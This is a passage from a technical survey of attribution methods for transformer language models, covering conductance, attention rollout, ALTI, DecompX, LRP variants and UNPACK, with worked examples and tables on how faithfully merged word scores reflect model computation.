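Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training could end at either of two equivalent networks depending on its random starting point. The explanation would then differ for no reason that a user could observe. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) describes a related problem in image models. Rao and colleagues tested layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that passes the output score back through the layers under rules for each type of layer. Under some of these rules, the scores change when software merges a batch normalisation layer into the layer next to it or replaces it with a small convolution, even though the model's output stays the same. They also point out that someone could construct an equivalent model in which relevance flows to parts of an image that have no connection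 to the output.

There is a good reply to the requirement itself. The reason for scoring components separately was to tell apart networks that reach the same output in different ways, so their scores had better depend on the implementation. Suppose a review contains "superb" ($x_1$) and "brilliant" ($x_2$), and two networks score it as

$$A=x_1+\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),\qquad B=x_2+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$$

Networks $A$ and $B$ both compute the larger of the two inputs. When both words are present, "superb" supplies the whole score in $A$ and "brilliant" adds nothing, while in $B$ the reverse is true. The rescale rule, with a score of 0 for a unit that doesn't change, gives "superb" and "brilliant" scores of 1 and 0 in $A$ and 0 and 1 in $B$. The Shapley values are ½ and ½ in both networks. They correctly describe the effects of deleting words, but they miss a real fact about the wiring that the rescale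 scores capture. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to explain a network's behaviour from input to output rather than facts of this kind, and they list "the logic employed by the network" among the things they left out.

So the requirement should apply to only some of the numbers in a merged account. A word's total should be the same in $f$ and $g$ if readers will use it to predict what happens when the word changes, but the entries for individual components can differ because the components differ. The rescale rule lets the wiring affect the total as well as the entries, so a reader who sees a total of −1 instead of −0.5 can't tell whether the word or the wiring is responsible. In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSHAP doesn't guarantee implementation invariance. They suggest using it for debugging or for finding leads to investigate, and recommend slower methods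 with firmer guarantees, or simpler models, for high-stakes decisions where these are feasible.

### Conductance

One kind of chain gives invariant totals as well as separate entries for the components. It is called conductance, and Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define it by splitting integrated gradients among the units of a hidden layer. The conductance of a unit $u$ for the input $x_i$ is

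$$\text{Cond}_i^{u}(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The first factor in the integral is the unit's effect on the output, and the second is the input's effect on the unit. Their product is the part of the input's effect that goes through this unit. By the chain rule, these products, summed over all the units in the layer, equal the input's full gradient at every point on the path. The integrals therefore sum to the input's integrated gradients score. Summing over the inputs as well gives the change in the output, so conductance is complete at every hidden layer.

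Conductance multiplies the two effects at each point on the path and then averages the products, whereas a chain of separately computed scores averages each effect first and then multiplies the averages. The results differ when the two effects vary together, because the average of the products then differs from the product of the averages.

The network $g$ shows how this happens. Its two hidden units are $u_1=\max(0,x_1-1)$ and $u_2=\max(0,x_2)$, and both inputs increase gradually from (0, 0) to (3, 1).

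| Share of the path completed | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_1-u_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ | −⅓ | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first hidden unit stays off for a third of the way, so the hidden values follow a bent path. The output doesn't respond to them until the halfway point. Conductance, computed along this path, gives the first input 3 × ½ = 1.5 and the second −1 × ½ = −0.5, which are the integrated gradients scores for the whole network.

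Now suppose that one researcher explains the hidden layer and another explains the output. The second knows only that the hidden units went from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and draws a straight line between those points. After the starting point, $u_1$ is larger than $u_2$ everywhere on that line, so the output responds to changes in the hidden units along the whole line, and the units get scores of +2 and −1. Passing these scores back to the inputs gives +2 and −1 again, the same as the rescale rule. Both researchers used integrated gradients correctly, but the second one's path went through hidden values that the first one's path never produced.

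*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) states the general result that a unit's total conductance equals its integrated gradients score when the hidden layer follows the path induced by the input. Layer integrated gradients moves the hidden layer along a straight line instead, so its scores don't chain with those from earlier layers.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of hidden units that detect the same pattern. For each of 100 images, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and measured how far the score for the predicted label fell. The correlation between conductance and the fall in score was 0.79. When they ranked filters by activity instead, the correlation was 0.07. A simpler method, which multiplies a filter's activity by its gradient, reached 0.92,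 but they argue that the test artificially favours this method because removing one filter is close to measuring a gradient. On average, removing 3.7 filters was enough to change the predicted label.

They also studied a network trained to judge the sentiment of reviews. Many more filters mattered for each text than for each image. Most contributed to either positive or negative sentiment but not both, and the researchers could identify hidden units that captured negation. Identifying such units could help someone repair a model that misreads "not good".

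Conductance has the same limits as integrated gradients. In the threshold example it still gives the two words ⅓ and ⅔, because the straight path at the input determines the totals. It's also slower than a single backward pass. Dhamdhere and colleagues used only 100 images because their calculation didn't scale well.

More importantly, conductance divides a single attribution for the whole model among its components, rather than merging scores computed separately. The encoder's conductance can be computed alone and attached to the embedding's scores later only if both calculations follow the same path. In the loan example, the companies would have to exchange gradients at every step of the path rather than one set of scores.

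An exact chain adds little when the components are the embedding and the encoder. Each embedding vector comes from one token, so the embedding step passes the vector's whole score to that token, and the result is ordinary integrated gradients for the whole model. Any new information would have to come from splitting the encoder into smaller components.

### A test within one layer of BERT

In their 2026 paper on layer-wise integrated gradients (LIG), Suzuki and colleagues measured how well a chain of separate scores works inside the encoder BERT. They split each layer into two steps. The first goes from the token vectors to the outputs of the twelve attention heads. The second goes from those outputs through the residual connection, normalisation and feed-forward block to the next layer's vectors.

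Integrated gradients needs a single number to explain, and these steps produce vectors. The researchers therefore use the distance between a vector and its value at the baseline. They score each step separately and divide by the total, so that the scores at each position become shares that sum to 1. Let $a_{ij}^{h}$ be the share of token $i$ in the output of head $h$ at position $j$, and $m_j^{h}$ the share of that head in the layer's output at the same position. The chained share is

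$$\hat c_{ij}=\sum_{h=1}^{12}a_{ij}^{h}\,m_j^{h}$$

Suppose a layer has two heads. "Not" has a share of 0.6 in the first head and 0.1 in the second, and the heads have shares of 0.7 and 0.3 in the layer's output at "good". The chained share of "not" is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45.

The researchers also apply integrated gradients to the whole layer directly, without first computing scores for the heads. If chaining works, the two lists of shares should agree. Suzuki and colleagues measured the distance between them for 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text, and averaged it over all positions and twelve layers. They tried many combinations of baselines for the two steps. The best result depended heavily on the baseline for the whole layer.

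| Baseline for the whole-layer scores | Smallest distance |
|---|---|
| The vector of the token at the output position | 0.214 |
| A vector of zeros | 0.769 |
| The token's own vector, with its own share filled in afterwards | 0.784 |

Moving 15 percentage points of credit from one token to another produces a distance of about 0.21, and a distance of 0.77 corresponds to moving about 54 points.

Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances between these groups, so this comparison can't establish that the token's own vector is the better baseline. Only results with the same whole-layer baseline are comparable, because changing that baseline changes the list that the chained shares have to match, and therefore the scale of the distances.

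One reason follows from the formula for integrated gradients. When a token's own vector is the baseline, that vector doesn't change along the path, so its contribution to its own position is exactly zero. The chained list and the whole-layer list can both have a zero there, so they agree on this entry automatically. The omission matters because Brunner and colleagues found that a token was usually the largest single contributor to the vector at its own position. The last row of the table shows the result when the researchers estimate the missing share, using its proportion in a run with a zero baseline, and include it in the whole-layer scores.

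The residual connection probably also matters. In the second step of the chain, the heads' outputs fade in from their baseline while the residual stays at full strength. With the token's own vector as the baseline, the residual at that position also stays fixed in the whole-layer calculation, so the two calculations are consistent on this point. With a zero baseline, the residual fades in only in the whole-layer calculation. The two-researcher version of $g$ had the same problem, since its second step followed a different path from the first. Suzuki and colleagues don't measure how much of the 0.769 comes from this mismatch.

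Within each group, the baseline for the second step has little effect. Replacing zeros with the heads' outputs from the start of the attention path, so that both steps share a starting point, changed the smallest distances by at most 0.001. The baseline for attention and the treatment of the token's own share mattered more. With the token's own vector as the whole-layer baseline, filling in the token's own share only in the attention step raised the distance from 0.214 to 0.239.

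The chained shares sum to 1 at every position, even in the groups where they match the whole-layer shares poorly. The formula guarantees this because the shares within each head sum to 1, and so do the shares of the heads themselves.

The paper's illustration of information flow doesn't depend on chaining scores, because the researchers drew it from whole-layer scores with a zero baseline. For one sentence about a firm's falling income, it shows contributions mostly from nearby tokens in the first layer, links between distant phrases around layer 4, and a more even spread in the last layers. The researchers describe their reading of it as qualitative.

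Each comparison in the test also covers only one layer. The average includes all twelve layers, but the researchers never multiply the shares from one layer by those from the next, and they don't follow a word to the output head. They chose BERT's smaller version because scoring every head at every step takes a lot of computation. A complete chain would need eleven more links between layers, and the mismatches could build up or partly cancel.

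## Methods that carry word contributions through the whole model

Suzuki and colleagues scored the steps of a layer separately and then checked whether the scores fitted together. Other researchers first choose a rule for combining the steps, then measure what the rule requires at each one. They usually replace each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output for the text being analyzed, so that the steps can be chained. The methods differ mainly in how much of the model they include and whether they carry a single number or a whole vector from one layer to the next.

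### Attention rollout

The simplest of these methods needs only the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights of all the heads in layer $l$ into one matrix $W^{(l)}$, whose rows show how much each position draws on every other. To account for the residual connection, they mix in the identity matrix $I$, and then they multiply the layers:

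$$A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 W^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=A^{(L)}\cdots A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$$

Each row of $R$ gives the shares of the input words in one final vector. Take a text of two words and a model of two layers, with the residuals already included:

$$A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first position's final vector, the first position in the layer below has weight 0.8 and the second has weight 0.2. Word 1 makes up 0.9 of that first position and 0.2 of the second, so its share of the final vector is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Word 2's share is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. This is the same sum over paths that works for linear networks, with attention weights in place of the network's weights.

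The shares would be right if every layer only mixed its input vectors in these proportions. But attention mixes value vectors, which vary in length, and the equal split between attention and the residual connection is a guess. Rollout also leaves out normalisation, the feed-forward blocks and the output head, so the 0.24 would stay the same if someone replaced a sentiment classifier's output head with one that detects sarcasm. The 0.24 also doesn't show whether the word counted for or against the model's decision.

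Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment model, a smaller relative of BERT trained on SST-2, they compared the scores with gradients instead. Both correlated very weakly with the gradients, at 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout.

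In decoder-only models, every later position can attend to the first words of a text, so rollout gives those words too much credit unless the researcher corrects for this bias. *AtMan* (2023) reports that an adapted rollout, tested on a generative decoder with the SQuAD question-answering dataset, had an average precision of 23.1. The paper's own method, which changes the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output, had an average precision of 73.7.

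### The debate about attention as explanation

Rollout can't be more reliable than the attention weights it combines, and researchers disagree about how much those weights explain. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) summarises the evidence that attention weights are useful for explanation. Some heads in BERT follow recognisable patterns, such as attending to a token at a fixed offset or to a particular grammatical relation. In another transformer, attention matched grammatical dependencies best in the middle layers.

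The best-known paper by critics of using attention as an explanation is Jain and Wallace's "Attention is not Explanation" (2019). Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) report in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that critical studies found that attention correlates weakly with other measures of importance and that quite different attention patterns can lead to similar predictions.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A head that reliably links verbs to their subjects contains information about grammar, but this doesn't show that the word with the highest weight changed the decision. To show that, you also need to know what the head copied from the word.

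Heads in GPT-2 often give a large weight to the marker at the start of a text, although its value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) traced credit from predictions back to the input in two ways. When they divided credit according to attention weights and feed-forward activations alone, the marker received 28.9 per cent of the positive credit on a name-completion task and was the top-ranked token in 32 per cent of prompts. When they divided it according to what each position or neuron wrote, the marker's share fell to 18.8 per cent and it never ranked first. On ordinary text, the share fell much less, from 9.2 to 6.5 per cent.

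Eggen and colleagues try to make attention a sounder basis for attributions. They multiply each attention weight by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero, average the products over layers and heads, and compute Shapley values from the result. In the simplest of their three versions, the score for a set of words is the sum of the entries between the classification marker and those words. Each word then adds the same amount whatever other words are present, so its Shapley value equals its entry, and the scores cannot show an interaction such as that between "not" and "good". Eggen and colleagues accept that the values describe a substitute for the model and are only as faithful as that substitute.

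### Adding values, residuals and normalisation

In 2020, before their work on cancellation inside BERT's layers, Kobayashi and colleagues addressed the missing value vectors with a norm-based analysis. It measures a word's contribution to a position as the length of the weighted value vector that the position receives from it. A word with an attention weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.05. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, four times as much despite receiving less attention.

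A year later they added the residual connection and the normalisation that follows it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write the contribution of position $j$ to position $i$ as a vector, which in condensed notation is

$$T_i(x_j)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,L\Bigl(\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}W^h x_j+\delta_{ij}\,x_i\Bigr)$$

Here $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, and $W^h$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The term $\delta_{ij}$, which is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, adds the residual. $L$ is the linear part of the normalisation and $\sigma_i$ is its scale. Apart from biases, these vectors add up exactly to the output of the attention block. Treating $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ as constants is an approximation, because both would change if the words did.

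GlobEnc, a 2022 method, uses the lengths of such vectors, includes each layer's second residual connection and normalisation, and combines the layers by rollout. It still omits each layer's feed-forward block.

Lengths have no direction, which is the main objection of Ferrando and colleagues. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each contribution is to the block's actual output $y_i$:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\bigr)}$$

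The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose two words contribute (3, 1) and (−1, 1), which add up to an output of (2, 2). Measured by ordinary length, their shares are 69 and 31 per cent. Under ALTI, the output's size is 4. The first vector is at distance 2 from the output, so it scores 4 − 2 = 2. The second is at distance 4, so it scores 0, and the first word gets the entire share.

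ALTI also multiplies its matrices through the layers, as rollout does. Ferrando and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked words from each text, or kept only those words, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. These are the averages for BERT on SST-2:

| Method | Fall after removing top words (higher is better) | Fall after keeping only top words (lower is better) |
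|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients, by vector length | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| ALTI | **0.317** | **0.044** |

ALTI was best or tied for best in all six combinations of model and dataset. Most of its advantage over norm-based scores seems to come from using distance to the output instead of length. With the same kind of norm, this change raised the first measure on SST-2 from 0.134 to 0.300. Adding the layer's second normalisation made almost no difference.

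ALTI's scores are still shares without signs, and they stop at the final vector.

### DecompX

Turning a vector into one number after every layer also discards information that the next layer needs. A word may contribute a long vector in a direction that the next layer's weights happen to cancel, and rollout would pass its large share upwards anyway. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, therefore keep the vectors. At every position $i$ and layer $l$ they store one vector for each input token $k$, and these vectors add up to the model's own:

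$$x_i^{\,l}=\sum_k x_{i\Leftarrow k}^{\,l}$$

A 20-token review needs 400 vectors per layer instead of 20. Each part goes through the same matrices as the whole. Attention weights and normalisation scales keep the values they had in the original run. For the curved activation function $f$ in the feed-forward block, Modarressi and colleagues draw a straight line from the origin to the point where the unit actually is, and multiply every word's part by the slope of that line:

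$$\theta=\frac{f(\zeta)}{\zeta},\qquad f(\zeta)=\sum_k\theta\,\zeta_{\Leftarrow k}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the unit's total input and $\zeta_{\Leftarrow k}$ is the part from token $k$. DecompX splits each bias among the tokens according to the size of the bias's dot product with each token's part. It treats the output head the same way, so each token gets a signed score in logits, and the scores sum to the logit.

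DecompX can therefore assign biases to words, unlike the sum that Mickus and colleagues worked out, but how it divides them is a convention. In the earlier threshold example, $\max(0,h-2)$, the two words contribute 1 and 2 to $h$. DecompX splits the bias of −2 into −⅔ and −1⅓, leaving the words with scores of ⅓ and ⅔. The rescale rule gave the same scores, while the Shapley values were ½ each.

The straight line has a more serious weakness when one word switches a unit off. Suppose "good" contributes +1 to a unit and "not" contributes −3. With BERT's GELU curve, an input of −2 gives an output of about −0.05, so the line's slope is only 0.023 and "not" gets a score of −0.07 for this unit. Without "not", the unit's input would be +1 and its output 0.84, so deleting the word would raise the output by 0.89. The score therefore misses most of the suppression, which matters for a model that has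 to handle negation.

Even so, DecompX did well when Modarressi and colleagues masked the words it ranked highest. They fine-tuned BERT for four tasks: sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI), question answering (QNLI) and hate speech detection (HateXplain). They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the average fall in the predicted class's probability, where a larger fall is better.

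| Version | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without feed-forward blocks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without output head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward blocks added | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |

Biases hardly affect the ranking. Feed-forward blocks matter on three tasks but not on QNLI. The output head matters on all four, and on SST-2 leaving it out removes more than half of the effect. But without the head, the researchers had to rank words by vector length, so this row also reflects the loss of the contributions' signs. A word that counts against the prediction then ranks high, and masking it can make the model more confident.

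The last two rows come close to isolating the benefit of carrying vectors instead of numbers. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that this step clearly helps, and the figures support that on MNLI, QNLI and HateXplain. But on SST-2, the sentiment analysis task, GlobEnc is ahead, 0.326 to 0.288. DecompX's large lead on that task therefore depends on the output head and the signs that come with it.

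The same point weakens the comparison with gradient methods. Integrated gradients scored 0.340 on SST-2, but the researchers had reduced its signed values to vector lengths, which drop the sign and no longer add up to a meaningful total. A signed version might have scored closer to DecompX.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Rao and colleagues tested on image models, works in the opposite direction to DecompX. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, set out the version for language models. Let $R_j$ be the relevance of an output $z_j$ of a linear layer, $z_i$ one of the inputs and $w_{ij}$ the weight between them. Leaving aside a small number that stabilises the division, the input receives

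$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns relevance to each input in proportion to its contribution. Relevance passes through activation functions unchanged. The 2022 extension of LRP to transformers treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants.

This method is very close to DecompX. Passing relevance through an activation unchanged is the same as using the slope $f(\zeta)/\zeta$, and both methods freeze the same quantities elsewhere. DecompX multiplies the frozen steps from the words upwards and this method multiplies them from the logit downwards, but the product is the same. Apart from their treatment of biases, the two should give a word the same total score.

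Arras and colleagues also prove that ordinary gradient software can compute LRP if it treats the frozen quantities as constants. The result is a gradient multiplied by an input. Their experiments show that the freezing has a large effect.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) no longer treats attention weights as constants. When the model multiplies a weight by a value, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between them. This matches the Shapley values of a product when the baseline for both factors is zero. The weight's half continues through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a word can get credit for changing where the model attends. If "not" makes the classification marker attend more to "good", LRP with frozen weights can't credit "not" for that.

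At the softmax, AttnLRP uses the gradient multiplied by the input. For an attention score $x_i$ whose weight is $s_i$, the rule is

$$R_{x_i}=x_i\Bigl(R_{s_i}-s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Bigr)$$

This step doesn't preserve the total relevance. Suppose two positions have attention scores of 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the weights are assigned relevance of 0.3 and 0.1. The first score then receives less than 0.01 and the second receives nothing, so almost all of the 0.4 is lost. The justification is that softmax gives non-zero weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output acts like a bias that doesn't belong to any word.

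### The 2025 comparison

Arras and colleagues compared these backward methods with ALTI-Logit, a successor to ALTI. ALTI-Logit starts with direct logit attribution, then uses ALTI's matrices to trace the attention blocks' contributions to the logit back to words. The feed-forward blocks' contributions count towards the total, but the method doesn't assign them to any earlier word.

The task was to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the quantity to explain was the difference between their logits. Every sentence had at least one noun of the other grammatical number between the subject and the verb, as in "the key to the cabinets". The researchers used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences, identified the subjects with a parser, and kept only the model's correct predictions. This table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens was part of the subject.

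| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | – | 0.560 | **0.641** | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | **0.867** | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | **0.885** | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | **0.884** | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
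| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | **0.885** | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

No method is best on every model. AttnLRP leads by a wide margin on Llama but comes third on GPT-2, and on BERT base the size of the gradient does just as well. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the ranking depends on the model family when the components are so similar. A researcher with a new model therefore has no good basis for choosing a method in advance.

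Ordinary gradient × input is close to random on GPT-2, while LRP, which is the same calculation with some quantities frozen, reaches 0.738 and 0.823. Freezing these quantities makes the scores less accurate as a measure of the model's response to tiny changes, but much better at finding the subject in this test.

The subject is the right answer by the rules of English, but a model could use some other clue. The distracting nouns make this less likely, because a model that copied the number of the nearest noun would often be wrong, and these models were right in 92 to 97 per cent of cases. Some reference answers in an earlier benchmark were wrong because it took the first subject in the sentence even when that subject belonged to a different verb. On a related measure of how high the true subject ranks, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 for GPT-2 small with these errors and 0.81 after they were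 corrected.

### How a chain can lose its later layers

In some chains, the pattern of scores depends less on the later layers as the chain gets longer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined methods that pass scores backwards through image classifiers. One popular rule keeps only positive contributions, so each layer becomes a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. The early layers therefore turn any scores from the later layers into nearly the same pattern, and only its overall size can change.

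The two-word rollout shows how this happens. In the first layer, the two positions' shares of word 1 are 0.9 and 0.2, a difference of 0.7. After the second layer they are 0.76 and 0.34, a difference of 0.42. If we repeat the two layers until there are twelve, as in BERT, the shares are 0.588 and 0.583. A thirteenth layer would average two nearly identical rows, so its attention pattern could hardly change the result.

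In the experiments, the explanations of "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for a picture of a cat and a dog were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues also replaced the later layers' parameters with random numbers, which ruined the predictions but barely changed many of the explanations. Of the methods they tested, only DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule avoided the problem. Both let positive and negative contributions mix. When they removed this mixing from DeepLIFT, it had the same problem.

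| Method | What it multiplies from layer to layer | Does the theorem's mechanism apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Shares from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| GlobEnc and ALTI | Shares from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| DecompX | Vectors, by positive and negative weights | No |
| LRP as given above, and AttnLRP | Relevance, by positive and negative ratios | No |

The loss in a twelve-layer model depends on its matrices. If every position keeps most of its own vector, the rows stay distinct through more layers. ALTI's good results suggest that the loss is tolerable in BERT.

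Biccari and colleagues found that the rows of the rollout matrix became more alike with depth in transformers that use one token per metabolic variable to predict a person's age. They treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not as a faithful attribution of the prediction. Rollout's complete rankings of the variables agreed only weakly with SHAP's.

### One graph for words and components

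Most of the methods above produce one total for each word. UNPACK, a method from a May 2026 paper by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, also measures how much of each word's effect went through each component, which is what merging was meant to find. It works with the model's own heads and neurons, whereas another kind of attribution graph uses learned features.

It relies on a similarity between the two kinds of block. Just as attention takes a weighted sum of value vectors, a feed-forward block takes a weighted sum of the rows of its second matrix, with the neurons' activations as the weights. UNPACK holds both sets of weights at the values they had in the original run, along with the normalisation scales. The credit then moves in three steps:

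1. Each component starts with its direct term in the logit, as in direct logit attribution.
2. The component's credit goes to the positions or neurons that supplied its output, in proportion to how much each wrote in the relevant direction.
3. Each position's or neuron's credit goes to the earlier components that produced it. For attention, a third goes through the query, a third through the key and a third through the value.

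The last two steps repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings. The equal thirds are a choice that doesn't follow from the structure of the model.

UNPACK conserves credit only "up to the soft floor", a safeguard against dividing by almost zero. It shares out credit by dividing each contribution $r_i$ by the sum of the contributions, but keeps the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of their magnitudes. For contributions of +3.0 and −2.5, this floor is 4.4, so one unit of credit is split into +0.68 and −0.57, and only 0.11 of the unit remains. Without the floor, the shares would be +6 and −5, and the numbers would grow very large over many layers. Credit is fully conserved only when opposing contributions make up no more than a tenth of the total magnitude. Given how much cancellation Oskin found in real models, large losses may be common.

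Without the floor, though, word rankings were no better than chance in a test on 15 prompts, while every floor setting of 0.2 or higher worked.

Chen and colleagues tested each kind of output separately. To test the links between components, they cut a component's connection to later attention or feed-forward blocks and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within layers, the rank correlation between UNPACK's scores and this drop in prediction quality ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. UNPACK takes these scores from the graph's links before it moves any credit, so this experiment doesn't test the three steps.

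To test routes, the researchers used a task that earlier work had analysed in GPT-2 small. The prompt mentions Alice and Bob, then describes Bob giving a drink to someone, and the model should answer "Alice". Earlier experiments had found heads that suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. UNPACK ranked the suppressing heads first among the query inputs and tenth among the key inputs, so it identified both the right heads and the right kind of connection.

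That ranking excludes the model's first layer. When those heads are included, the suppressing heads fall to third place, because first-layer heads receive a lot of credit on every prompt, even when no name repeats. Chen and colleagues compared the prompts with versions that used three different names. In those versions, the heads known to matter appeared much less often in the routes, while the first-layer heads remained. The comparison identifies credit that is unrelated to the task, but it requires a suitable second prompt, which many real texts don't have.

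The last test evaluated word scores. The researchers set word embeddings to zero, starting with either the most or the least important words, and measured the gap between the two resulting probability curves for 300 sentences, with a larger gap being better.

| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 |
| LRP with frozen attention weights | 0.049 |
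| Random ranking | −0.001 |

Information Flow Routes gives unsigned scores that don't depend on which next word the researcher wants to explain. It nearly ties with UNPACK, so this test provides little evidence about whether UNPACK's signs and word-specific scores are right.

AttnLRP's result also depended on which number it divided among the words. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, but this shared offset is arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change any prediction. When AttnLRP started from the raw logit, it mostly explained the offset and ranked words better than chance in only 6 per cent of sentences. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary raised this to 99 per cent.

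UNPACK assumes that normalisation comes before each block, as in GPT-2 and Pythia. BERT normalises after each block, so UNPACK would need a different decomposition to work on the sentiment classifier that Thogesan and colleagues studied.

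## How to test whether merged scores are faithful

Thogesan and colleagues judged their merged scores mostly by whether the explanations made sense. This measures plausibility (how reasonable an explanation looks to a person) rather than faithfulness (how closely it reflects what the model computed). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes both from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals.

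A merged heat map can look right and be wrong. Suppose a model has learned that reviewers who write "movie" are harsher than those who write "film". It gives both "dull movie" and "movie" a score of −0.6, and gives both "dull" and an empty review 0. A researcher scores each word by how far its vectors point in a direction typical of negative words, scales each component's scores to sum to 1, and averages them across components.

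| Word | Embedding | Encoder | Merged | Change in the model's score if the word is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "movie" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.6 |

The heat map shows "dull" in dark red, and most people would accept it without question. The vectors may encode that "dull" is a negative word, but the output head doesn't use that information. A faithful map would highlight "movie", which readers would probably mistake for a bug.

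### Deletion tests

The two most common tests of faithfulness delete words and measure the change in the model's confidence. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the text $x$, and $r_k$ the $k$ words with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{Comprehensiveness}(k)=p(x)-p(x\setminus r_k),\qquad \text{Sufficiency}(k)=p(x)-p(r_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence after deleting the top $k$ words, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words, so a low value is good, despite the name. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness naturally rises as more words are deleted, so two methods are comparable only if they delete the same number. Researchers usually average over several values of $k$.

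For "dull movie", the model's probability of a negative label is about 0.65, and a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.50. The merged map ranks "dull" first, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.15. Ranking "movie" first gives a comprehensiveness of 0.15 and a sufficiency of 0, so the tests detect the mistake in the merged map. The experiments on ALTI and DecompX used tests of the same kind.

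The main objection is that deletion produces strange inputs. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) points out that such texts were absent from the model's training data and are unlikely to appear in use. If a test cuts a long review to its two top words, "charm formula", the model's confidence may fall only because it handles fragments badly.

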